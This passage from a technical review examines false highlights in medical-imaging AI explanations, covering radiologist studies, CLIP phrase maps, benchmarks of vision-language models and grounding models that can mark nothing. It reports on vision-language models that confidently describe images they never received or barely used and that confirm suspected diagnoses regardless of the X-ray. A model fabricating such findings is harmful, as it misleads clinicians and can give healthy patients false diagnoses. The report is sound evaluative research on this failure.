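But the sample is very small. Even if none of the 56 correct answers changed, the true rate of harm could be about 5%. In the first chapter's example of 1,000 X-rays, that would mean about 40 extra false diagnoses among the 819 patients whom the model had correctly cleared. Answers could also have changed in both directions, which the totals would not show. And the readers had committed to an answer before they saw the map, which may have made them reluctant to change it, whereas a clinician who opens an X-ray with the overlay already on has no earlier answer.

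The small rise in sensitivity is weak evidence too. It was five more correct readings out of 330, and the study had no group that looked at the X-rays a second time without a map. Some of the five may have come from the second look alone.

Wollek and colleagues also made ten random maps from blurred noise, but showed them only on X-rays with a pneumothorax. Showing them on normal chest X-rays would have tested whether a meaningless highlight is enough to make radiologists see disease.

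### A box around the suspicious area

Some products mark the suspicious area with a box instead of a heatmap. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether a box changes the effect of a wrong AI result. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The "AI" was a sham. A member of the team chose its results and made 12 of them wrong, labeling eight healthy patients "abnormal" and four cancer patients "normal".

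In one session the radiologists believed that the AI's result would be deleted, and in the others that it would stay in the patient's file. The table shows how often they made the same error as the AI on those 12 X-rays.

| | Unneeded CT (AI wrongly "abnormal") | Missed cancer (AI wrongly "normal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| Result on file, no box | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 80.5% | 26.7% |
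| Result on file, with box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Most of the harm to healthy patients came with the word "abnormal", which raised the share of unneeded scans by about 35 points even without a box. Adding the box did not make this worse. Bernstein and colleagues list a decrease in false positives among their key points, but their data do not support this, since the drop from 86.0% to 80.5% was not significant (p = 0.19). They analysed five radiologists, who each read the eight X-rays once per session, so the drop amounts to about two readings out of 40.

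All the radiologists also saw the box in the last session, when they were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could have hidden some harm from the box or produced the small improvement. The eight X-rays were evidently difficult, because the radiologists wanted a CT for about half of them before any AI was involved. The box also surrounded something that really does look suspicious, so the results give little evidence about highlights in implausible places.

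Radiologists missed significantly fewer cancers in the box session than in the session with the result on file and no box (p = 0.04). However, the software drew boxes only on X-rays it called "abnormal", so the X-rays with missed cancers had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which they could then devote to X-rays without boxes. The order of the sessions could also explain the difference.

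The AI gave a false alarm on eight of the 45 healthy patients, or 18%, and in Kayser and colleagues' study 30% of the advice was wrong. Real products can have lower error rates. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, three products made between 6.5 and 14.7 false detections per 100 examinations, while the human first readers made 0.2. A lower error rate means fewer false highlights, but it may also make each one more persuasive. Bernstein and colleagues presume that radiologists follow a wrong result more readily when they think the system is accurate.

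### Separating the highlight from the verdict

A more recent study of brain scans found that false marks strongly affected inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in weakened arteries, with and without AI annotations. Some of the annotations marked harmless variants, such as an artery that splits and rejoins. Inexperienced readers rated scans with a false mark "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

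The mark in that study also served as the AI's report of an aneurysm. The readers may have seen an aneurysm because the mark drew their attention to an odd vessel or because they trusted the AI's judgement, and the results don't show which.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 radiographers and students whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. The participants answered once from the X-ray alone, again after seeing a heatmap, and again after learning the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. This order is better for isolating the heatmap's effect, because a heatmap shown before the diagnosis can influence the reader only through what it highlights.

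The AI gave the right diagnosis for only 12 of the 21 examinations. Rainey and colleagues report that its feedback improved participants' accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray showed an abnormality. This overall result covers the heatmap and the diagnosis together, so it does not show which of them caused the harm. Each participant saw only three examinations, and results from limb X-rays may not apply to chest X-rays.

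The table shows which of the studies can separate a false highlight from a false verdict.

| | Same wrong output with and without a highlight | Highlight beside a correct "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Yes, in separate groups | No separate result |
| Kayser and colleagues | Yes | No, the advice always named a finding |
| Wollek and colleagues | Yes, one after the other | Yes, in 60 readings |
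| Bernstein and colleagues | Yes, but the box always came last | No, boxes appeared only with "abnormal" |
| Aneurysm study | No | No |

Where the comparison was possible, the false verdict seems to have caused most of the harm, and the highlight did not increase or reduce it much. The right-hand column is nearly empty, although it covers what happens when a radiologist opens the pneumothorax map of a healthy patient. The retinopathy study cannot fill it either, because its published results for healthy eyes combine correct and wrong grades.

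### Checking the model or reading the patient

*How explainable AI affects human performance* covers 68 experiments, most of them with everyday photographs and people without medical training. Of the 47 that compared showing a map with showing no explanation, 55% found a benefit, 30% found a harm, and 70% found no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because many experiments had several results.

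Much of the variation depended on the task. Maps helped most consistently when people had to find bugs or biases in the AI. In such tasks, where people judged the AI, maps tended to be more useful when the AI was wrong. When people had to judge the image, as a radiologist does, maps helped only when the AI was right. This undercuts the argument for using maps in the clinic, which depends on maps helping people judge an image when the AI is wrong. The review's finding for medical experts is based on the retinopathy study alone, and later results from Kayser and colleagues suggest an exception when a poor map accompanies wrong advice.

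Maps did not usually make medical experts more accurate overall, either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

When learners saw maps as feedback while practising on hard-to-distinguish categories, they did better in a later test without maps. Maps could also help when the task was to locate something, as in an experiment where one kind of map helped experienced chess players choose a move.

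Even when looking for bugs, people did not always act on what the maps showed. In two experiments, participants who saw the maps were less willing to recommend a biased AI for sale, but they did not reject it completely. Some of the clinicians who saw highlighted bones and still diagnosed pneumonia may have reacted similarly.

A developer who looks through several hundred maps can notice that they repeatedly highlight bones or chest drains, and can then test whether the model depends on those features. A doctor looking at one patient's map can't check for a pattern like that.

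## Vision-language models asked about findings that are not there

The classifiers in the earlier chapters score a fixed list of conditions, so a radiologist can open a map only for findings that the developers included. A vision-language model accepts any phrase along with the image. A doctor can type "pneumothorax", "rib fracture" or the name of a disease that never shows on an X-ray, and can get a map for each. This makes false highlights easier to produce, because most of what a doctor might type is absent from any one patient.

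### From a phrase to a map

Many of these maps build on CLIP, a model that learned from pictures with captions. CLIP has one network for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and training makes the vectors of a picture and its own caption more similar than those of a mismatched pair. The image network also produces a vector for each patch, a small square of the image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, define the most basic map as

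$$M = \mathcal{N}(\mathcal{I}(\mathcal{R}(F_i F_t^{\top})))$$

Here $F_i$ holds the patch vectors and $F_t$ the vector of the phrase, all scaled to length 1. Their product gives each patch's similarity to the phrase, which lies between -1 and 1. $\mathcal{R}$ arranges the similarities in a grid, and $\mathcal{I}$ stretches the grid over the image. $\mathcal{N}$ rescales each similarity $s$ to $(s - s_{\min})/(s_{\max} - s_{\min})$, so the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1.

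The table applies this to images with only four patches. The similarities are invented, and the brackets show the brightness after rescaling.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumothorax", X-ray without one | 0.21 (1) | 0.20 (0.67) | 0.19 (0.33) | 0.18 (0) |
| "Rocket launch", same X-ray | 0.05 (1) | 0.04 (0.67) | 0.03 (0.33) | 0.02 (0) |
| "Pneumothorax", X-ray with one | 0.35 (1) | 0.20 (0.12) | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.18 (0) |

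On the X-ray without a pneumothorax, the four patches' similarities to the phrase differ by at most 0.03, but rescaling stretches this difference over the whole range of colours. "Rocket launch" produces exactly the same map, although every patch is much less similar to it. On the X-ray with a pneumothorax, one patch clearly stands out, and the rest of the map is darker. Patch 1 reaches full brightness in all three maps. Rescaling always produces a brightest region unless all the similarities are exactly equal.

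Li and colleagues found two more problems when they made such maps from photographs. The background was often brighter than the object named in the phrase. They trace this to layers that link unrelated parts of the picture, since CLIP is not trained to match individual patches to words. The maps also had bright spots in irrelevant places. Very similar spots appeared when they entered an empty text string, so some of the colour does not depend on the phrase.

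Their remedy, which includes removing features that many categories share, made the maps overlap much better with the objects. A map for an absent finding could still contain a false highlight, however. In a simplified example, an empty string gives the four patches similarities of 0.200, 0.190, 0.180 and 0.169. Subtracting these from the values for "pneumothorax" on the X-ray without one leaves 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.011. These differences are almost equal, as they should be for an absent finding. But if the software rescales them, patch 4 gets the brightest colour and the others the darkest, so the false highlight moves instead of disappearing.

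### A chest X-ray and a rocket launch

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation map reveals when an image is irrelevant to the question asked about it, such as a chest X-ray paired with a question about a rocket launch. They wanted a warning signal so that software that answers questions about images could withhold an answer in such cases.

One study adapted Grad-CAM to text by replacing the score for a condition with the similarity between the image and the prompt. It computed maps for nine prompts, each paired with a related image, a real but unrelated image and a blank image. The maps came from the last six of the 32 layers in the image network, a large version of CLIP.

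The maps also highlighted features when the image was unrelated to the question. They marked structural edges in a chest X-ray when the question was about a rocket launch, and the texture of a cat's fur when the question was about lung opacity. On blank images, the colour was nearly uniform or scattered at random.

Edges that are prominent in CLIP's patch vectors can stay prominent in the map for almost any phrase, partly because the image network processes the X-ray without access to the text. The patch vectors are therefore the same for "rocket launch" as for "pneumothorax", and the software uses the phrase only at the end, when it compares vectors.

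A highlight at the edge of the lung is obviously false if the model was asked about a rocket launch. If the model was asked about a plausible but absent disease, such as pneumothorax, the same highlight would look like a finding, because radiologists look for pneumothorax there.

Miah and colleagues also used the maps to classify images as related, unrelated or blank. This gave the right answer in only six of the 27 cases (22%), when guessing would get about nine right. The maps' AUROC for separating related from unsuitable images was 0.543, where 0.5 is chance. With 27 maps, a rough calculation puts the true value anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.8, and Miah and colleagues advise against treating 0.543 as a precise measurement. Another method, attention rollout, reached 0.750 on the same cases. The pilot therefore shows that text-based Grad-CAM can colour an irrelevant image, but not how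 often it does so.

A larger check with 400 examples supports the same conclusion. It measured how much attention Gemma3-4B, a small vision-language model, gave to the image when answering. Attention was 0.223 when the image and question matched and 0.155 when the image was unrelated. It was highest, at 0.277, when there was an image but no question. A model can therefore give an image high attention without finding anything in it that answers a question.

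### A score instead of a map

Miah and colleagues replaced the map with a score called TC-LIA. At each of CLIP's 32 layers, their method compares every image patch with the question and averages the ten highest similarities. When the image and question are related, this average typically rises from about 0.12 in early layers to about 0.20 in late ones. When they are unrelated, it barely rises. The final score is a weighted sum of four numbers.

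The table shows the calculation for a question about a condition in which the ventricles are enlarged. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered "hydrocephalus", a build-up of fluid in the brain, for both the correct image and an unrelated one. When given a black rectangle, it answered "dilated cardiomyopathy", a heart disease; the heart also has ventricles.

| | Weight | Related image | Unrelated image |
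|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the whole image to the question | 0.50 | 0.3814 | 0.1929 |
| Average of the best patches, late layers | 0.25 | 0.2409 | 0.2108 |
| Rise from early to late layers | 0.15 | 0.1422 | 0.1015 |
| Slope over all layers | 0.10 | 0.0085 | 0.0060 |
| Score | | 0.2731 | 0.1650 |

The best-matching patches of the unrelated image are almost as similar to the question as those of the correct image (0.21 against 0.24), so a patch map would show little of the difference between the images even without rescaling. Nearly nine tenths of the gap between the two images' scores comes from the similarity of the whole image to the question, which a patch map leaves out.

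The main test ran 14 vision-language models on 19,004 pairs of an image and a question. Each question appeared with its own image, another image from the same collection, an image from a different collection, and a black rectangle. Miah and colleagues call a confident answer in any of the last three cases a mirage, and they define the mirage rate as the share of all pairs that produce one. Those three cases make up three quarters of the pairs, so the highest possible rate is 75%.

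| | Mirage rate (share of all pairs) | Share of unsuitable pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models with an ordinary prompt | 57.3–75.0% | 76–100% |
| TC-LIA with a check for blank images | 7.5% | 10% |
| TC-LIA combined with other signals | 5.9–7.2% | 8–10% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest mirage rate with an ordinary prompt, and three small models had the highest possible rate. Some of these mirages are reasonable answers, though. For example, one question asks whether there is airspace consolidation on the left side. A model that receives another patient's chest X-ray can answer this, but the benchmark still counts a confident answer as a mirage.

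The combined detector also wrongly refused between 19% and 36% of the questions that came with the right image, depending on the model. A third of the unsuitable images were black rectangles, and a simple check of pixel brightness caught all of them without TC-LIA.

TC-LIA performs worst on the images most relevant to this report. Within ReXVQA, a large collection of questions about chest X-rays, its AUROC for telling the right patient's X-ray from another patient's was 0.497, no better than chance. In a smaller radiology collection, the AUROC was 0.626. When the unrelated images came from different collections, the average AUROC over all ten collections was about 0.92. So the score mostly reflects whether the question and the image belong to the same field.

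TC-LIA would also not help a healthy patient because a chest X-ray is the right image for the question "Is there a pneumothorax?" whether or not the patient has one. TC-LIA should therefore let the image and question through. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that it can assess relevance but not whether an answer is correct.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

The word "mirage" comes from *Mirage*, by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), which uses it more narrowly for cases where a model describes an image it never received and expresses no doubt. They gave models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 visual questions from 20 categories with the images removed. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that researchers often add in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

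Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain scan, heart trace, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diagnoses of disease were more common in total. They included heart attacks and melanoma, so a patient whose skin photograph failed to upload could receive a cancer diagnosis.

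A mirage is a written description produced without an image, so it is not a false saliency response, which needs an image to highlight. When there is a real image, an invented finding can still coincide with a false highlight. Suppose a model reports a pneumothorax mainly because the question mentions one, and the software then computes a map for "pneumothorax" on the patient's X-ray. The map will have a brightest region, and the doctor will see a written finding and a coloured patch that seem to confirm each other, although both can appear when the X-ray shows no pneumothorax.

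Good benchmark results do not rule this out, because a model can achieve them without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the ReXVQA questions without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the large vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have relied on patterns in the wording of the questions and answers.

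Models also describe images they received but hardly used. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) gave three versions of a vision-language model 400 medical questions, once with the right image and once with another image from the same collection. In 38% to 43% of cases, the model made a claim about what the image showed and gave the same answer for both images. Some of these answers may have been right for both. But the version trained on medical images by rewarding correct answers was the most accurate, at 58.8%, and also changed its answer least often, in 39.8% of cases. The version without this training was 56.5% accurate and changed its answer in 48.2% of cases.

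### Hiding the finding or swapping the patient

Changing the image and asking again is a direct way to test whether an answer depends on the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with nine systems and 2,575 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two of the systems received only text, and one, the classifier RAD-DINO, received only the image.

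The researchers repeated questions after changing the image in one of three ways. They covered the region where radiologists had marked the finding, covered an equally large region elsewhere, or substituted another patient's X-ray with the same label. The table shows how often each change affected the answer. The columns for the covered finding and the swap include only questions the system had originally answered correctly.

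| | Accuracy | Changed when the finding was covered | Unchanged when another region was covered | Unchanged after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.2% | 33.2% | 96.0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 24.5% | 90.3% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.9% | 17.5% | 90.1% | 78.7% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 60.1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 58.8% | 6.4% | 99.5% | 82.1% |
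| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 55.3% | 33.5% | 94.4% | 76.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 51.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 45.5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 43.0% | 40.0% | 56.0% | 84.5% |

A text-only model came within 5.7 points of the best system on the questions that both answered in a usable form. It also beat both medical models that received the X-ray. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answer about as often when the researchers covered an irrelevant region as when they covered the finding, though they tested this on only 25 cases.

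LLaVA-Med-7B is the clearest warning for doctors who type in a suspected diagnosis, because it would have confirmed almost any disease they asked about. It answered "yes" to 99.9% of the questions about findings that were present and to all the questions about findings that were absent. Its accuracy was still 51.4%, because "yes" was the correct answer to about half of the questions.

Lotfinia and colleagues did not evaluate maps, but their results limit what a map could explain. If a model gives the same answer whatever the image shows, no region of the image is the reason for that answer. Gradient and attention methods may still find small differences between regions, and rescaling would make those differences look like a normal map.

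Even the five systems that used the image did so for only some findings. Covering the marked region changed 63.2% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers about pneumonia. For atelectasis and lung opacity, four of the five systems never changed a correct answer. Systems also depended less on the marked region in X-rays taken from front to back, the usual method for patients too ill to stand. Covering the region changed 25.1% of Gemma-4-26B's answers on these X-rays and 73.0% on standard X-rays.

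A model may have used the finding even if its figure is low. One radiologist who took the same test changed 23.1% of correct answers when the finding was covered, and a second changed none. Only 48.3% of the boxes that the radiologists checked contained all the evidence for the finding. Fluid in both lungs, for example, remains visible when a box covers only one lung.

The swap test also cannot distinguish a model that reads X-rays perfectly from one that never receives the image when both X-rays show the same finding. If two patients both have a pneumothorax, the perfect model will answer "yes" for both, so 100% of its answers will stay the same, as will those of the model without the image. Replacing the X-ray with one that lacks the finding would separate the two, because the perfect model would switch to "no" and the other would still answer "yes". Lotfinia and colleagues suggest such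 a swap but did not run one. The covering test cannot test absent findings either, because it needs a marked region.

### Maps compared with evidence that the model needed

When a model does use the image, a map should at least highlight the part it used. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models and eleven methods for making maps. They started with X-rays on which experts had boxed the findings, asked each model whether there was evidence of the finding, and kept only the questions it answered correctly.

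They then used image-editing software to remove the finding from the box. If the model still answered "yes", they discarded the question, because the model had not needed that region. They also edited the area outside the box and discarded the question if this changed the answer. The remaining 3,940 cases therefore have a known region that the model needed. Few questions passed both checks (2.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering without written reasoning).

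The table shows the average IoU, as a percentage, for models that answered directly. Each column is a different collection of X-rays.

| | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

The regions marked by gradient-weighted attention contained practically all of the expert's box every time, as a box around the entire X-ray would. The method still looks like the best of the older ones on two of the three collections. On ImaGenome, where the experts' boxes are large, marking nearly everything gives a higher IoU than Grad-CAM does.

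The older methods performed poorly partly because of the cut-off used to turn each map into a box. When Xiong and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each method and model, the average IoU of Integrated Gradients doubled from 13.2% to 26.4%, still well below the 37.9% of their own method, MedFocus.

MedFocus starts with anatomy instead of pixels. It outlines eleven structures, such as the heart and each lung, by matching the patient's X-ray to a normal one with known outlines. It then blacks out a box around each structure, and around some combinations such as both lungs, and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. For a one-word answer, the measure is

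$$r_c = \min\left(1, \frac{p(\text{answer with structure } c \text{ hidden})}{p(\text{answer with the full image})}\right)$$

The structure with the lowest $r_c$ becomes the explanation. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question about an enlarged heart with a probability of 0.90, and hiding the heart reduces this to 0.36. Then $r_c$ is 0.36/0.90 = 0.4, and MedFocus marks the heart if no other structure has a lower $r_c$. MedFocus also names the structure, so a doctor can see whether the explanation makes medical sense. Its highest score was on ImaGenome, where it may have had an advantage because its list of structures came from that collection.

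Suppose a doctor asks whether a healthy patient has a pneumothorax, and the model answers "no" with a probability of 0.96. Hiding any one structure lowers this probability to no less than 0.90, so the lowest $r_c$ is 0.94. When no $r_c$ is below 0.75, MedFocus treats no structure as decisive and returns the entire image. This is less misleading than a red patch on one lung, but a box around the whole chest could still look like widespread disease. A blank overlay with a short message would be clearer.

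If hiding a lung made "no" much less likely, MedFocus would mark that lung with a box as the evidence against a pneumothorax. A reader who saw the box without the answer could mistake it for evidence of a pneumothorax, as with the maps for "no retinopathy". Xiong and colleagues could not measure how often either happens, because all their cases show a finding that the model correctly reported.

### Typing in a suspected diagnosis

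A map can also explain a diagnosis that the model did not make. Researchers who know the correct diagnosis, called the reference class, sometimes compute the map for it even when the model predicted something else. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.10 and heart failure 0.80. The map for pneumonia may highlight exactly the infected part of the lung. In a published figure, this looks like a success even though the model missed the pneumonia.

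A doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis does the same thing without knowing the right answer. Comparing the maps for two suspected diagnoses doesn't help, because each map is scaled separately. That is why "pneumothorax" and "rocket launch" produced identical maps in the four-patch example. Showing the unscaled similarities would reveal a difference, but a higher similarity would not prove that a disease is more likely, because some phrases may be more similar than others to every chest X-ray, including those of healthy patients. The developers would need to measure the usual range of similarities for each phrase on X-rays with and without the disease.

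Without such measurements, the doctor can still test the map with a nonsense phrase. If "rocket launch" lights up the same part of the lung as "pneumothorax", the highlight is no evidence of a pneumothorax. If it lights up a different part, the map depends on the wording, but the patient may still not have a pneumothorax.

A doctor can test whether the model's answer depends on the highlighted region by covering that region and asking again. In the first chapter's example, the patient's lung has expanded again but the drain is still in place. If the model answers "yes" to "pneumothorax" and switches to "no" when the doctor covers the drain, the drain was probably the reason for the first answer. If it still answers "yes", the evidence may lie elsewhere in the image, or the model may be answering "yes" only because the question mentions a pneumothorax. Asking the same question about an X-ray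 known to be normal would help distinguish these two explanations.

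## Systems that can mark nothing

Rescaling gave every phrase map in the last chapter a brightest patch. Developers can avoid this by making "no region" a possible result. They can train a model to return no box for some phrases, build a model that computes its prediction from the map, or hide the map when the score is low.

### Zero, one or several boxes

Many models that link a phrase to a region of an X-ray return exactly one box, so they draw a box for "no pneumothorax" just as they do for "left pleural effusion". *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson, 2025) describes an alternative called MedGrounder, which proposes five boxes for each X-ray and phrase and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. It then discards boxes below 0.8 and merges overlapping ones, which can leave several boxes, one or none.

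During training, an algorithm pairs each box that belongs to the phrase with the proposal that fits it best. Paired proposals have a target confidence of 1 and all others a target of 0, so a phrase with no region gives all five a target of 0. For a proposal with confidence $c$, the penalty is

$$-\ln(c) \text{ if the target is 1}, \qquad -0.1 \times \ln(1-c) \text{ if the target is 0}$$

A false box with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.23 to the total, and a real box that the model gave only 0.1 adds 2.30. Zhang and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 because most proposals have no box to match and would otherwise dominate the training. The factor also makes a miss add ten times as much to the total as an equally large error on a false box, so the model is probably biased towards marking something, and the high cut-off compensates for this.

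The training examples mattered more than this design. MedGrounder was first trained on Chest ImaGenome, a collection in which software had linked sentences from radiology reports to parts of the anatomy. One sentence, which ruled out fluid, pneumothorax and edema, came with six boxes. The developers deleted the boxes from sentences labeled as normal and used a language model to remove redundant ones, which left 64% of the sentences with no box. In a later test, the model trained on the original collection drew a box for every phrase that had no matching region, while the model trained on the cleaned collection correctly drew none for 86.5% of those phrases.

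The clean-up may lead to missed disease. It also removed all the boxes from a sentence that called early pneumonia "difficult to exclude" in a patient with extensive chronic changes at the base of both lungs. A model trained on such examples may learn to mark nothing when a report is uncertain, which is when a radiologist might most want to know where to look.

### Scores for an empty answer

Zhang and colleagues report negative accuracy, the share of phrases without a region for which the model draws no box. For phrases with regions, they count an answer as correct only if it has the right number of boxes and each overlaps its expert box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The table gives both measures for PadChest-GR, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists. TransVG always draws one box. MAIRA-2 is a much larger model that writes reports and adds boxes to them.

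| | No region (874 phrases) | One region (983) | Several regions (255) | All (2,112) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransVG | 0% | 54.4% | 0% | 25.3% |
| MAIRA-2, report mode | 91.0% | 45.8% | 14.9% | 60.7% |
| MedGrounder | 89.7% | 47.6% | 24.5% | 62.2% |
| MedGrounder without the first training stage | 99.8% | about 0% | about 0% | 41.3% |

MedGrounder still drew a box for about 90 of the 874 no-region phrases. Its large lead over TransVG in the last column comes from the rest, where it drew none. On the 1,238 phrases that do have a region, each model got about 43% exactly right.

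The bottom row shows why negative accuracy is useless on its own. Without the first training stage, the model almost never drew a correct box, which gave it the best negative accuracy in the table. It also beat TransVG overall, because 41% of the phrases have no region.

The other test collection, MS-CXR, has no such phrases, so it cannot be used to test whether a model draws nothing when it should. On its 176 test phrases, MedGrounder was exactly right 57.0% of the time, about the same as an earlier model from the same group that draws only one box (57.4%). MedGrounder did better on phrases with several regions (27.4% against 0%) and worse on phrases with one (65.2% against 73.2%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that deciding how many boxes to draw makes the task harder. Some of the lost accuracy may come from disease that the model left unmarked, but the scores don't distinguish missing boxes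 from misplaced ones.

### Absent findings and findings without a box

A phrase can lack a region because the patient does not have the finding or because the finding has no clear location. *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection that contains both kinds. The radiologists drew no boxes for its 3,422 sentences that report something as absent or normal. They also drew none for about 820 (11.7%) of the 7,037 findings that were present. Many of these were diffuse conditions such as osteopenia (thin bones) or overinflated lungs. The radiologists were instructed to leave a diffuse finding unmarked if its boxes would cover more than half the image.

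About one in five no-region phrases therefore names something the patient has. A model that draws no box for osteopenia gets full credit, although the patient's bones are thin. Most of the other phrases do not name a particular disease. Of the reports with any negative sentence, 84.4% have only one, which typically amounts to "no (other) significant findings".

The remaining phrases, such as "no pneumothorax", do name an absent disease, but they also state that it is absent. A program could score well on them by ignoring the X-ray and searching for "no" and "normal". A doctor who types "pneumothorax" for a patient without one gives no such clue. Every phrase in PadChest-GR comes from the report on the same X-ray, so none wrongly states that a disease is present. The 89.7% therefore mostly measures how well MedGrounder recognises negative sentences, and its score could be much lower when an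 absent condition is named without a negative word.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to that situation when they had MedGrounder add boxes to reports written by other models. Such a report can include a pneumothorax that the patient does not have, and MedGrounder then receives the phrase without a "no". One of the experiment's scores, grounding F1, covers only factually correct sentences, so a box drawn for an invented finding cannot lower it. Another, spatial F1, counts invented findings, and MedGrounder scored 28.2% on MAIRA-2's reports. But misplaced boxes also lower spatial F1, so it does not measure how often MedGrounder left an invented finding unmarked.

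MedGrounder is designed to address the query problem, one of the three causes of false highlights in the first chapter, in which a map exists only because somebody asked for it. It also avoids the display problem, because it uses the same cut-off of 0.8 for every patient and does not stretch a weak response to full strength. But if the model has learned to treat a chest drain as a pneumothorax, it can still draw a box around the drain with a confidence of 0.95.

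### A verdict computed from the map

The retinopathy model that Djoumessi and colleagues tested does not need a separate method to explain its output. It divides a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels into overlapping squares of 33 by 33 and gives each square a number for its evidence of retinopathy and another for its evidence of a healthy eye. These numbers form two evidence maps, $A^{\text{DR}}$ and $A^{\text{healthy}}$. The score for each answer is the average of its map over all $N$ squares:

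$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A^c_{ij}$$

With two possible answers, the probability of retinopathy is $1/(1+e^{-(s_{\text{DR}}-s_{\text{healthy}})})$. If we subtract the healthy map from the retinopathy map, a positive total means a probability above 50%, and a negative total means a probability below 50%. The sign of the total always matches the model's answer because the model computes its answer only from these maps.

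The unprocessed maps of ordinary networks such as CheXNet also add up to the score, apart from a constant, but each of their cells can depend on a large part of the image. Each cell in this model's map depends on only one small square, so a highlight cannot come from something on the other side of the retina.

The agreement applies to the whole map, not to each square. Suppose the map of a healthy eye has only four squares, with differences of -6, 1, 0 and -3. The average is -2 and the probability of retinopathy is 12%, so the verdict is correct. The second square, at 1, still counts as evidence for retinopathy, and a display that marks the highest value would put a box on it.

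To keep such leftovers small, Djoumessi and colleagues added a penalty to the training that grows with the absolute size of every value in the maps. Training then pushes each square towards zero unless a different value improves the predictions, so a healthy eye can have an almost empty map. This leaves less weak evidence for the display to amplify, but the colour scale can still mislead. In some published examples, the software drew boxes where the map showed no visible colour. The evidence there was positive but too weak to show on the scale.

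The design also missed more disease than a standard network (ResNet-50) trained on the same photographs. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for 1,838 diseased and 5,118 healthy test images.

| | Sensitivity | Missed disease | Specificity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with built-in map | 70.9% | about 535 | 97.7% | about 118 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.5% | about 432 | 96.7% | about 169 |

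The built-in model missed about 100 more diseased eyes and raised about 50 fewer false alarms. Some of this difference may come from the choice of cut-off. However, its AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off, was also lower (0.904 against 0.935), as was its sensitivity on seven of the ten outside collections.

Djoumessi and colleagues also showed two clinicians 30 images that the model had wrongly called diseased with a confidence above 75%. The boxes typically contained real anomalies, such as microaneurysms, that were too few or too mild for a diagnosis. Others contained features unrelated to retinopathy, such as cloudy spots in the gel that fills the eye. In two published examples, one clinician diagnosed retinopathy and the other did not, because there was only one microaneurysm. By the definition in the chapter on healthy eyes, one is enough for a grade of "mild", so some of these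 highlights may be correct and the reference labels wrong.

### Healthy eyes with and without boxes

Six ophthalmologists tested the model on photographs of healthy eyes, mild retinopathy and moderate retinopathy. In three tasks, they decided whether each eye had retinopathy. They had no help in the first task. In the second, they saw the model's answer and confidence. In the third, they also saw up to 12 boxes around the squares with the most evidence. Each task had 20 images of each kind, and the model was wrong on five of every 20.

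| | Alone | Model's answer | Answer and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Correct, mild retinopathy | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Correct, all eyes | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Time per healthy eye | 15.8 s | 16.3 s | 11.2 s |

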